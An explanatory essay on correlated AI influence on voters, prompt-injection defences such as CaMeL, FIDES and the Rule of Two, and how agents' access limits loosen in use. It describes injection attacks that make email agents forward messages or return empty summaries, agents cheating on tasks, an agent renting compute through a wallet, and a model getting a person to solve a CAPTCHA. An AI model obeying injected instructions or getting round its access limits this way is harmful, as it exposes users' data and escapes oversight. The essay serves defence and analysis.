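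Nobody could ask about every group, because 10,000 people form 2^10,000 of them. But Dinur and Nissim also proved that a manageable number of randomly chosen groups is enough if the errors are well below √*N*, which is 100 here. The hospital therefore has to give less accurate answers or answer fewer questions.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues later developed a way to measure the loss, called *differential privacy*. An answer has a privacy loss of at most ε if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any possible answer by a factor of at most e^ε. When ε is 0.01, that is a change of about 1 per cent. Under *basic composition*, *k* such answers have a total loss of at most *k*ε. *Advanced composition* gives a lower figure when there are many answers. Except with some small probability δ, the total is at most

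ε√(2*k* ln(1/δ)) + *k*ε(e^ε − 1).

The table uses ε = 0.01 and a δ of one in a million.

| Answers | Basic composition | Advanced composition |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 6.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 153 |

The first term in the formula grows only with the square root of *k*, because some of the noisy answers point away from the truth and partly cancel the others. The second term reflects the answers' slight average tendency to point towards the truth. It grows in proportion to *k* and is the larger term by a million answers. Protection is weak long before then, since a loss of 6.3 allows the odds on what someone's record contains to change more than 500-fold.

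The count has to include everyone who might pool their answers. If the hospital allowed 100 questions per account, each account's loss would be small, but 24,000 accounts working together could ask 2.4 million questions.

### A thousandth of a vote

Influence on people adds up in a similar way. The total effect of a tendency shared by all the conversations grows in proportion to the number of people, while the total effect of random differences between conversations grows only with the square root of that number.

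Two papers published in December 2025 measured how much a single conversation can change someone's views. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in the UK talk with one of 19 language models, which argued for positions on 707 political issues. Talking with a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message. The most persuasive set-up moved people by an average of about 16 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained. Training a model to persuade, or instructing it to pack in information, increased its persuasiveness much more than tailoring arguments to the individual did, but also tended to make its claims less accurate.

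In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, a paper in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues tested models that argued for real candidates. Before the 2024 US election, they randomly assigned more than 2,000 Americans to talk with a model supporting either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

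These effects are large for political persuasion, but the conditions favoured the models. The participants had agreed to take part and spent several minutes discussing politics, which many users of an assistant never do. They also reported their opinions, which need not match how they would vote. A slight lean in everyday answers would presumably have a much weaker effect, so suppose that it changes each person's chance of voting for a candidate by 0.1 percentage points, or a thousandth of a vote. If 100 million people use the assistant and every shift favours the same candidate, the total is

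100,000,000 × 0.001 = 100,000 votes.

If each shift is equally likely to favour either candidate, independently of the others, most of them cancel. The typical total is then

√100,000,000 × 0.001 = 10 votes.

### Copies with the same lean

Whether the total is nearer 10 or 100,000 depends on how closely the shifts agree. Let ρ be the correlation between any two of them, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always point the same way. For *n* people who each shift by *s*, the typical total is

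*s*√(*n*(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)).

A correlation of 0.0001 raises it from 10 votes to about 1,000, and a correlation of 0.01 raises it to about 10,000. A survey of a few thousand users could not distinguish a correlation of 0.0001 from zero.

Every copy of an AI model has the same weights, so the copies are likely to share biases that would vary among a hundred million human advisers with different upbringings and opinions. If training makes one copy slightly favour a candidate, all the others will too, even if nobody intended it and the copies never plan or communicate with each other. Some biases do cancel out in an election, though. A model that flatters its users may push each of them further in the direction they already favour, which could make voters more extreme without changing the result.

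Agents that see one another's work could become still more alike, because they may copy whatever seems to succeed. Suppose that each of 10,000 agents has a 1 per cent chance of cheating on a task when it works alone, so that about 100 cheat. If they work in teams of ten instead, and one agent's cheating is enough to make its whole team cheat, about 9.6 per cent of the teams will cheat, or about 960 agents.

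Someone who tested these agents one at a time and multiplied the cheating rate by the number of agents would have predicted that only 100 would cheat. Cheating on a task differs from influencing voters, but predictions of either fail if they treat the agents as independent.

### What makes the total smaller

Competition between models only partly reduces this effect. If five equally popular models share the 100 million users, and each leans towards one candidate or the other at random, each model moves 20,000 votes. The typical net shift is then 20,000 × √5, or about 45,000 votes, instead of 100,000. It could be larger because the five leans may not be independent, since developers train on much of the same text and some train on the answers of their rivals' models.

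Effects also fade. If 40 per cent of a shift survives for a month, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, the 100,000 votes fall to 40,000 by an election a month later. But people keep using their assistants. If the assistant produces the same new shift every month, and each month leaves 40 per cent of what was there before, the total approaches

100,000 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 167,000 votes.

Detecting the influence in voters would be very hard. In a close race, an experiment would need about four million people in each of two groups to have a good chance of finding a difference of 0.1 percentage points. In total, that is roughly a hundred times as many people as took part in all of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Examining what the model writes is much easier. If it is supposed to favour two candidates equally often but favours one of them 51 per cent of the time, ten thousand test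 questions will usually give some sign of it. However, the testers have to think of the right subject and ask about it the way users do.

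## Do access limits protect an AI agent better than training does?

An AI agent that sorts someone's email also reads whatever strangers send them. Suppose an attacker sends a message with a hidden instruction to forward a month of internal messages to an outside address. If the agent obeys, the attacker gets the messages without breaking into anything. Engineers call this *prompt injection*. Developers have tried to stop it both by training models to ignore such instructions and by restricting what agents can do after reading them, so it is a good case for comparing the two.

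Training a model to ignore an attacker's instructions is difficult because the model receives the user's request and the attacker's text as one sequence of tokens. A model that is good at following written instructions will tend to follow the attacker's too, unless it can distinguish them from the user's.

### What a thief needs

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", proposed a rule in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that doesn't depend on the model telling an attacker's instructions from the user's. He argues that stealing data through prompt injection requires an agent with access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send data out. If the agent lacks any one of these, the theft fails even if the model follows the attacker's instructions.

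Willison lists more than a dozen products in which people had found this weakness, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft's Copilot. The companies usually fixed it by blocking the route through which data could leave. But such routes are easy to miss, because even an agent that can only load an image from a web address can put stolen data in the address. The rule also covers only theft, so an agent that can't send anything could still follow a stranger's instruction to delete the inbox.

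Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025) extends Willison's rule to cases like this. It allows an agent to do at most two of the following in one session: process untrustworthy input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person has to supervise, for example by approving the agent's actions. An email assistant could comply by reading only messages from trusted senders, or by sending mail only to trusted recipients.

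The Rule of Two would still permit a research agent that reads any web page and fills in forms, as long as it has no private data. A hostile page might get that agent to post spam, and Meta says the rule doesn't cover spam, the agent's own mistakes or false information in its answers. Meta also warns that users may approve actions without reading them.

### Planning before reading

A useful email assistant usually needs all three properties. CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, lets an agent have them but controls how it combines them. It divides the work between two language models, which I will call the planner and the reader, and an *interpreter*, ordinary software that carries out the plan.

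Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's latest email and remind him about a meeting. The planner sees the request but not the email, and writes a short program:

1. Fetch the latest email and store it as *email*.
2. Ask the reader for Bob's address in *email*, and store the answer as *address*.
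3. Send the reminder to *address*.

The interpreter then runs the program. The reader processes the email but has no tools, so it can only return an answer. If the email contains an order to forward the whole inbox, the inbox isn't forwarded, because the program has no forwarding step and the order never reaches the planner.

The attacker could instead write that Bob has a new address and give their own, which the reader may then return. Willison's earlier design, which also used two models, had no defence against this. CaMeL's interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Since *address* came from *email*, which a stranger could have written, the interpreter treats the address as untrusted.

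Before every action, the interpreter runs a *policy*, a short piece of code that checks the proposed action against the records and allows or denies it. In this example, the policy allows the agent to send mail only to trusted recipients. If the user hasn't already approved the address, the interpreter can stop and prompt them for approval.

The attacker can influence the value of *address* but not the record of where that value came from. More persuasive wording therefore doesn't help the attacker, and neither the planner nor the reader has to be good at spotting tricks.

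### Tasks that the policies block

Researchers often test such systems on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated workspace, travel, banking and Slack accounts where they can plant attacks. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL's released code, and none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. In a separate test, *Kairos* (2026) found that an undefended agent completed 87.0 per cent of ordinary tasks and that 28.3 per cent of attacks on it succeeded.

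The share of tasks an agent completes under access limits varies a good deal between tests. CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) and 49 of 97 in *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), in a test without attacks. *CaMeLoT* compared CaMeL with the paper's own extension of it, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model. Both systems blocked 17 tasks for breaking a policy, and both failed at another 22 because the planner's program didn't do what the user wanted. A better planner could fix many of the 22 failures, but the 17 blocked tasks would need different programs or looser policies.

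Some tasks may be impossible to allow safely. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, point out that many of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. If a stranger could have written the file, the user is asking the agent to follow untrusted instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent.

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built a similar system called FIDES. Its planner chooses one step at a time, whereas CaMeL's planner writes its program in advance. FIDES replaces untrusted text with a label, such as "body of email 1", which the planner can pass to a tool without reading the text. If the planner reads the text, FIDES treats the whole conversation as untrusted from then on and blocks sensitive actions.

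FIDES can also have an isolated model answer a yes-or-no question about the hidden text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. The attacker can then influence the planner by at most one bit, which a policy may accept. Costa and colleagues didn't use this option in their AgentDojo tests, which gave these completion rates for ordinary tasks with GPT-4o:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
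|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered some of the tasks lost to the policies, except in travel, where the policies blocked little and GPT-4o had trouble using the labels. With o1, a better reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks.

The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent without policies and none against FIDES with them. AgentDojo's automatic scoring had recorded three successes against FIDES, but the researchers rejected these after inspecting them. Across all their tests, they rejected cases where the software had blocked the action, but also cases where the policy allowed what the attacker wanted or where the attack changed only some text. Their count of zero therefore means that no attack broke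 a policy, though an attacker may still have got something they wanted.

The test also helped FIDES because Costa and colleagues used AgentDojo's own attacks to decide which data to distrust. They marked every field that at least one of the attacks used, but a company protecting a real agent doesn't have a list of the attacks it will face.

### How well do trained models resist?

A score of zero on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence by itself. AgentDojo includes a defence in which a model discards the tools that a task doesn't seem to need. That defence let 20 attacks through in Costa and colleagues' test, but none of 576 in *The Same Zero* (2026), which used a different model and different attacks. For CaMeL and FIDES, the design is better evidence than a score, because it shows why a whole class of attacks should fail.

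No such argument supports defences that rely on training or detection, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) reported that adaptive attackers can get past them. But trained resistance has improved a great deal since then.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Some attempts succeeded against every model, with success rates from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The security company Gray Swan builds a benchmark from the attacks in its contests that work on many models. On this benchmark, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, attackers succeed against that model 0.1 per cent of the time with one attempt and 1.0 per cent of the time with 15. The lowest success rate against another developer's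 model was 9.2 per cent after 15 attempts, and most were between 24 and 53 per cent.

These figures depend heavily on the attacks used. In July, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quoted a rate for Claude Opus 5 of 2.0 per cent after 15 attempts. The Fable 5.1 system card gives 4.8 per cent for the same model, on a version of the test with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Some of Opus 5's requests may also have gone to an older model in the later test, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

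Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 against attacks tailored to particular settings. Its extra safeguards include software that inspects what the model is about to read and, in the browser test, a check that blocks dangerous actions.

| Setting | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Scenarios broken with extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
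| Coding, against the stronger attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |

The first row shows a large improvement. In February, VentureBeat reported that attackers under similar rules succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 78.6 per cent of cases within 200 attempts, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards. The browser result is good too, although the attackers developed their attacks against an older model and didn't adapt them to this one.

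The successful attacks behind the poor coding result all came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's software uses when a request looks like hacking. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and resisted every attack in them. That is impressive, although the software had already diverted the requests that looked most like hacking. The attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios, an advantage that real attackers seldom have. Even if Fable 5.1 resists prompt injection, the product may not, because it sometimes uses another model.

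### Which protection is better?

CaMeL and Fable 5.1 were tested differently, so their success rates can't show which approach protects an agent better. CaMeL clearly reduces an agent's usefulness more, since it failed to complete between about half and 70 per cent of the ordinary tasks in the tests described here. Someone who wants an agent to summarise newsletters would probably do better with a well-trained model and Anthropic's safeguards.

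If an attacker sent the same email to a million people whose agents handle confidential messages and are equally vulnerable, even a 0.1 per cent success rate would mean about 1,000 thefts. The attacker can also keep trying new wording. A rule that the agent may send mail only to approved addresses blocks all of these attempts, provided the software enforces it correctly. Better training hasn't removed this advantage of access limits. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a public contest, sponsored by several developers, with large prizes for finding new attacks.

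### What the policies miss

Somebody has to write the policies and keep them up to date. If they are too strict, the agent keeps asking for permission, and users may start saying yes to everything. Willison mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a fake email while jet-lagged. Willison also admits that he still struggles with Amazon's permission system after two decades of work on application security.

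An attack can also succeed without breaking any policy. If a user asks the agent to send a summary of three emails, one of the emails can contain an instruction for the model reading them to return an empty summary. The agent then sends the empty summary to the right person, as the policy allows. Costa and colleagues could prevent this by also requiring the contents to be trusted, but then the agent couldn't send summaries of strangers' emails at all. Training the model that reads the emails to ignore injected instructions would help, so it makes sense to combine such training with the policies.

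An agent's choices can leak information. If it sends an email only when a confidential report mentions redundancies, an outsider who sees that email learns something about the report. FIDES blocks direct copying of secrets but not this kind of inference, because that would require full noninterference, which would bar the agent from almost any visible action after it had read something confidential. FIDES also doesn't cover leaks through timing or the size of network messages. CaMeL has a related weakness because its programs are written in a form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features of Python such as its error handling make it hard to guarantee where information flows.

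The software that enforces access limits can also contain mistakes, as the sandboxes of 2026 did. *The Same Zero* describes a program that checked the destination of each action before allowing it. The program looked for fields with names such as "recipient" and "email", but AgentDojo's email tool calls its fields "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", so the check would have missed them. Anyone comparing the program with the tool's definition could have found this mistake, and adding a few names would fix it. When a trained model obeys an injected instruction, an engineer usually has no line of code to correct.

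## Why do access limits loosen once a system is in use?

An access limit can loosen through a *leak*, in which it fails although its owner wants it to hold, or through a *grant*, in which someone entitled to lift it does so because the system is more useful without it. OpenAI's models reached the internet in 2026 through a leak, when a package service failed to keep them off it. The UK AI Security Institute's models reached it through a grant, because the institute had connected them so that they could download tools.

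Better engineering makes leaks rarer but can make grants more common, because people give more access to a system that has behaved well. Grants also attract less attention. OpenAI investigated its leak and published a report, but someone who connects an email account to an assistant has little reason to ask which safety claims depended on the assistant having no email access.

### Advice without action

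Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, proposed a limit that people might keep permanently. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, accused the institute (now MIRI) of neglecting the difference between a *tool* and an *agent*. Both calculate which action would score best on some measure. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool only displays the result, as Google Maps displays a route that the driver can ignore. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the action, and expected advanced AI to take the form of tools by default.

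Karnofsky's proposal combines a claim about access with a claim about what a tool is. The first is that a program with no instructions for acting has no channel for doing so. The second is that a tool wants nothing and so has no reason to trick its user, which sets it apart from the confined question-answerers that others had proposed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that an instruction to make suggestions and do nothing else is "just more English". A program that explains its plans has to select what to tell the user, and if it selects by predicting the user's reaction, the explanation is itself a way of acting on the world. Users may also have to trust advice they can't check, such as a DNA sequence for a protein that is supposed to cure cancer. Yudkowsky added that most software already acts without asking. A car adjusts its own fuel mix, and trading programs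 place orders in microseconds, because consulting a person would take too much time or effort, or add too little.

Even the best-known case for keeping AI systems as advisers, Karnofsky's, allowed for giving them more access later. His original post suggested letting a tool skip some human reviews of its data collection once those steps had proved reliable. In a comment on the reply, he outlined a procedure in which people examine the program's plans, adjust the program until the plans look safe, and carry them out by other means. They repeat this until they trust the results, "at which point more automation may be called for".

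### What a human check costs

Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that people will not be content with tools, partly because checking takes time. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make it at most 1/*h* times as fast. If an assistant takes a minute to prepare an order and its user takes a minute to check it, dropping the check would double the speed. If a better model prepares the order in six seconds, the check takes up 91 per cent of the time, and dropping it would make the process 11 times as fast. The temptation to drop the check therefore grows as the model improves, even if the check takes no longer.

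The check may also become less useful. Branwen describes chess contests in which people played alongside programs. At first the people chose most of the moves, but by around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided the games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

Branwen's other argument is that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. The Go program AlphaGo learned to predict human moves, but became superhuman only after playing against itself. Branwen adds that an agent can always choose to only give advice, so it should perform at least as well as a tool once it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. This doesn't show that the agent would be as safe as a tool, because only its disposition would keep it from acting, whereas a tool can't act.

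*Tools want to become agents* (2014) points out that a tool's own advice may favour lifting the limits on its access. If someone asks the tool for the best plan, that plan will often be to use the AI itself as an agent.

### From answers to purchases

*Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* (2023) credited Karnofsky with partly anticipating the boom in generative AI, but judged that Branwen was winning because people were turning text generators into agents as fast as they could. Later evidence has strengthened that judgement. In July 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) announced that ChatGPT could now do work using its own computer. According to Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Agent Can Create Your Spreadsheets and Presentations*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that people had wanted an agent that could move smoothly from thinking to acting.

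In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents that keep working when their users are away. They can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that on 2 December OpenAI extended them from a $100-a-month plan to a $20 one. Forlini describes the cost of computing as the obstacle to wider access, and that cost had since fallen. The newer GPT-6.2 Sol costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks.

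CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported in October that Meta's rival agent, Muse, had gained more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada in a month and a half. That figure doesn't show how many of those people let Muse read their email or use their money. But Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* reports that shopping is the most common use, at an average of $200 per purchase, and that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee on sales that Muse arranges. Once Meta charges that fee, it will earn more when users let Muse spend more.

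Branwen's economic argument has therefore held up well. The argument about intelligence is harder to judge. Models trained mainly to predict text became widely capable before companies sold them as agents, but rewarding correct answers later improved them a great deal. Karnofsky was right that developers can separate calculating from acting, and they still do so for some actions. Both Muse and Dots ask for approval before consequential steps, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta Muse vs ChatGPT Dots* (2026). But Engadget's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* found that Muse by default asks about only some actions.

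### What each new permission undoes

The claim that a model can't answer a question because the relevant information was filtered out of its training data no longer holds once the model has a search tool, since it can look the information up.

Claims that depend on keeping conversations separate no longer hold once an agent has memory. OpenAI's Dots agent draws on its users' past ChatGPT and Codex conversations, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers*. An agent that remembers an encrypted message from one conversation and the key from another can read the message. Memory also weakens Meta's Rule of Two, which limits the combination of capabilities an agent can have within one session. An agent might read a hostile web page on Monday, when it has no access to private data, and handle confidential files on Tuesday, when it reads nothing from strangers.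 Each session complies with the rule, but the agent's memory could carry a hidden instruction from the web page into Tuesday's session.

Letting an AI agent spend money can undo a limit on its compute. iAfrica reports that American subscribers to the $20 plan can let a Dot pay through ChatGPT's Wallet. Unless the wallet restricts what it can buy, an agent could rent computers beyond those its developer provides. It needn't spend much, since the price of an average Muse purchase would cover a typical successful GPT-6.2 Astra run on the AI Security Institute's hardest test network. Public models do, however, have filters meant to block such work.

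An agent can also get things done by asking people. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions an OpenAI model that thought up a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out of websites. Muse has its own email address, so it can send requests to people its user has never met. Even Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, can change the traffic because so many drivers follow its directions, as Branwen notes. A system's lack of hands therefore rules out a physical act only if nobody would perform the act on the system's advice.

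Permissions that are harmless on their own can also be harmful in combination. For example, an agent that can read private files could leak them once it can send messages. Ten connected apps form 45 pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more. Someone who checks only the eleventh app before approving it will miss all ten new pairs.

### A hundred patients, then four hundred

A pilot in Utah sets out its grants in advance. The state set aside its law requiring a licensed prescriber so that an AI from Nolla Health could prescribe acne treatments from 5 October. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes how the checks change:

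| Patients | What a physician reviews |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription, before it goes out |
| Next 400 | Every prescription, weekly, after it has gone out |
| All later patients | At least 10 per cent of prescriptions, once a month |

Through the hundredth patient, a physician reads every prescription before it reaches a pharmacy. After that, prescriptions can reach a pharmacy before a physician has read them. The AI still can't prescribe pills at any stage, provided the software enforces the list of eight creams and other topical medicines.

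If the physicians found no serious mistakes in the first 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. After 500 cases without a serious mistake, the upper limit would be about 0.6 per cent. The monthly checks are a much weaker safeguard. If they cover only the minimum, a single bad prescription has a 90 per cent chance of going unreviewed, and it would take 22 bad ones to give a physician a 90 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

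This is a reasonable risk with medicines whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. It would be less reasonable with stronger drugs, and the company hopes to expand the service. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* quotes the company's chief medical advisor as saying that it might one day treat patients from the age of 13 and is exploring birth control. Prescribing acne cream without problems would be poor evidence that the system could do either safely.

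According to HealthDay, the thresholds are numbers of patients, not results. Nolla must report any adverse event within 24 hours, and must also report how often the AI agrees with the reviewing physicians, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. Making each new stage depend on those figures would tie the grant to evidence. Utah is stricter with two other health companies, which need regulators' written approval before they reduce human oversight.

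### Taking access back

Utah has also withdrawn access. In an earlier pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renewed prescriptions. After the state's medical licensing board protested, Utah kept the pilot but removed two drugs from its list. Nobody can withdraw a fixed property, such as being a text predictor, in this way, because a system has it for every user at all times. Developers can retrain a model, but they can't retrain it temporarily for one customer.

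Personal agents offer similar controls. Muse has separate permissions for reading and writing. Dots' users can write rules about which actions need approval, and a new activity view lets them see what a Dot is doing and stop it. OpenAI also sells companies agents that start with one specific job, such as resolving billing issues. It says these agents take approved actions and refer other cases to people. Outsiders can also refuse access, as Amazon did when it blocked Muse from shopping on its site.

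Withdrawing access doesn't undo what a system has already done with it. A Dot, one of OpenAI's personal agents, may keep memories of a user's emails after the user disconnects the email account. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reports that users can't delete individual memories and have to delete the whole Dot instead. Doing without a system can also become harder over time, because people who rely on it may lose the skills they would need, as drivers do when they follow satellite navigation.

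### A claim with an expiry condition

Because permissions change, an access-based claim should carry a date and state what would end it. Suppose an accountancy firm wants to assure clients that its Dot won't email their tax records to anyone while doing background research. According to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, OpenAI gives Dots only read-only tools for this research, so they can't send messages, change the contents of apps or control a browser. The firm could record the claim like this:

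| Part | What the firm writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | On 4 December 2026, our Dot cannot send email while doing background research. |
| Grounds | The tools it has for this work can read our mail and files but have no command for sending. |
| Check | Our technician listed every tool and permission, then planted a message telling the Dot to email a test address. Nothing arrived. |
| Assumptions | OpenAI's software enforces the restriction. |
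| Not covered | Email the Dot sends in other tasks, data that leave by another route such as a search query, and staff who forward records on the Dot's advice. |
| Expiry | When anyone connects an app or changes a permission, when OpenAI changes the research tools or gives Dots their own email addresses, or on 4 March 2027, whichever comes first. |
| On expiry | We disconnect the Dot from client files until the technician has repeated the check. |

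The list of tools is the main evidence. The planted message adds little, because Dot might have ignored it even with the ability to send email.

The condition about email addresses could take effect soon, since OpenAI said in December that Dots would get them but gave no date. A Dot with its own address might send mail without using the firm's account, so the firm's mail permissions would look the same. A technician who checked only those permissions would still believe a claim that had become false.

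The check has a fixed date because some changes are never announced. If the firm checks every 90 days and a change comes at a random time, the claim will have been false for 45 days on average before anyone notices. A program that compares the current permissions with the recorded ones every night would cut the average to half a day. It would catch only changes that appear in the permissions list, so the technician would still have to repeat the full check by March.
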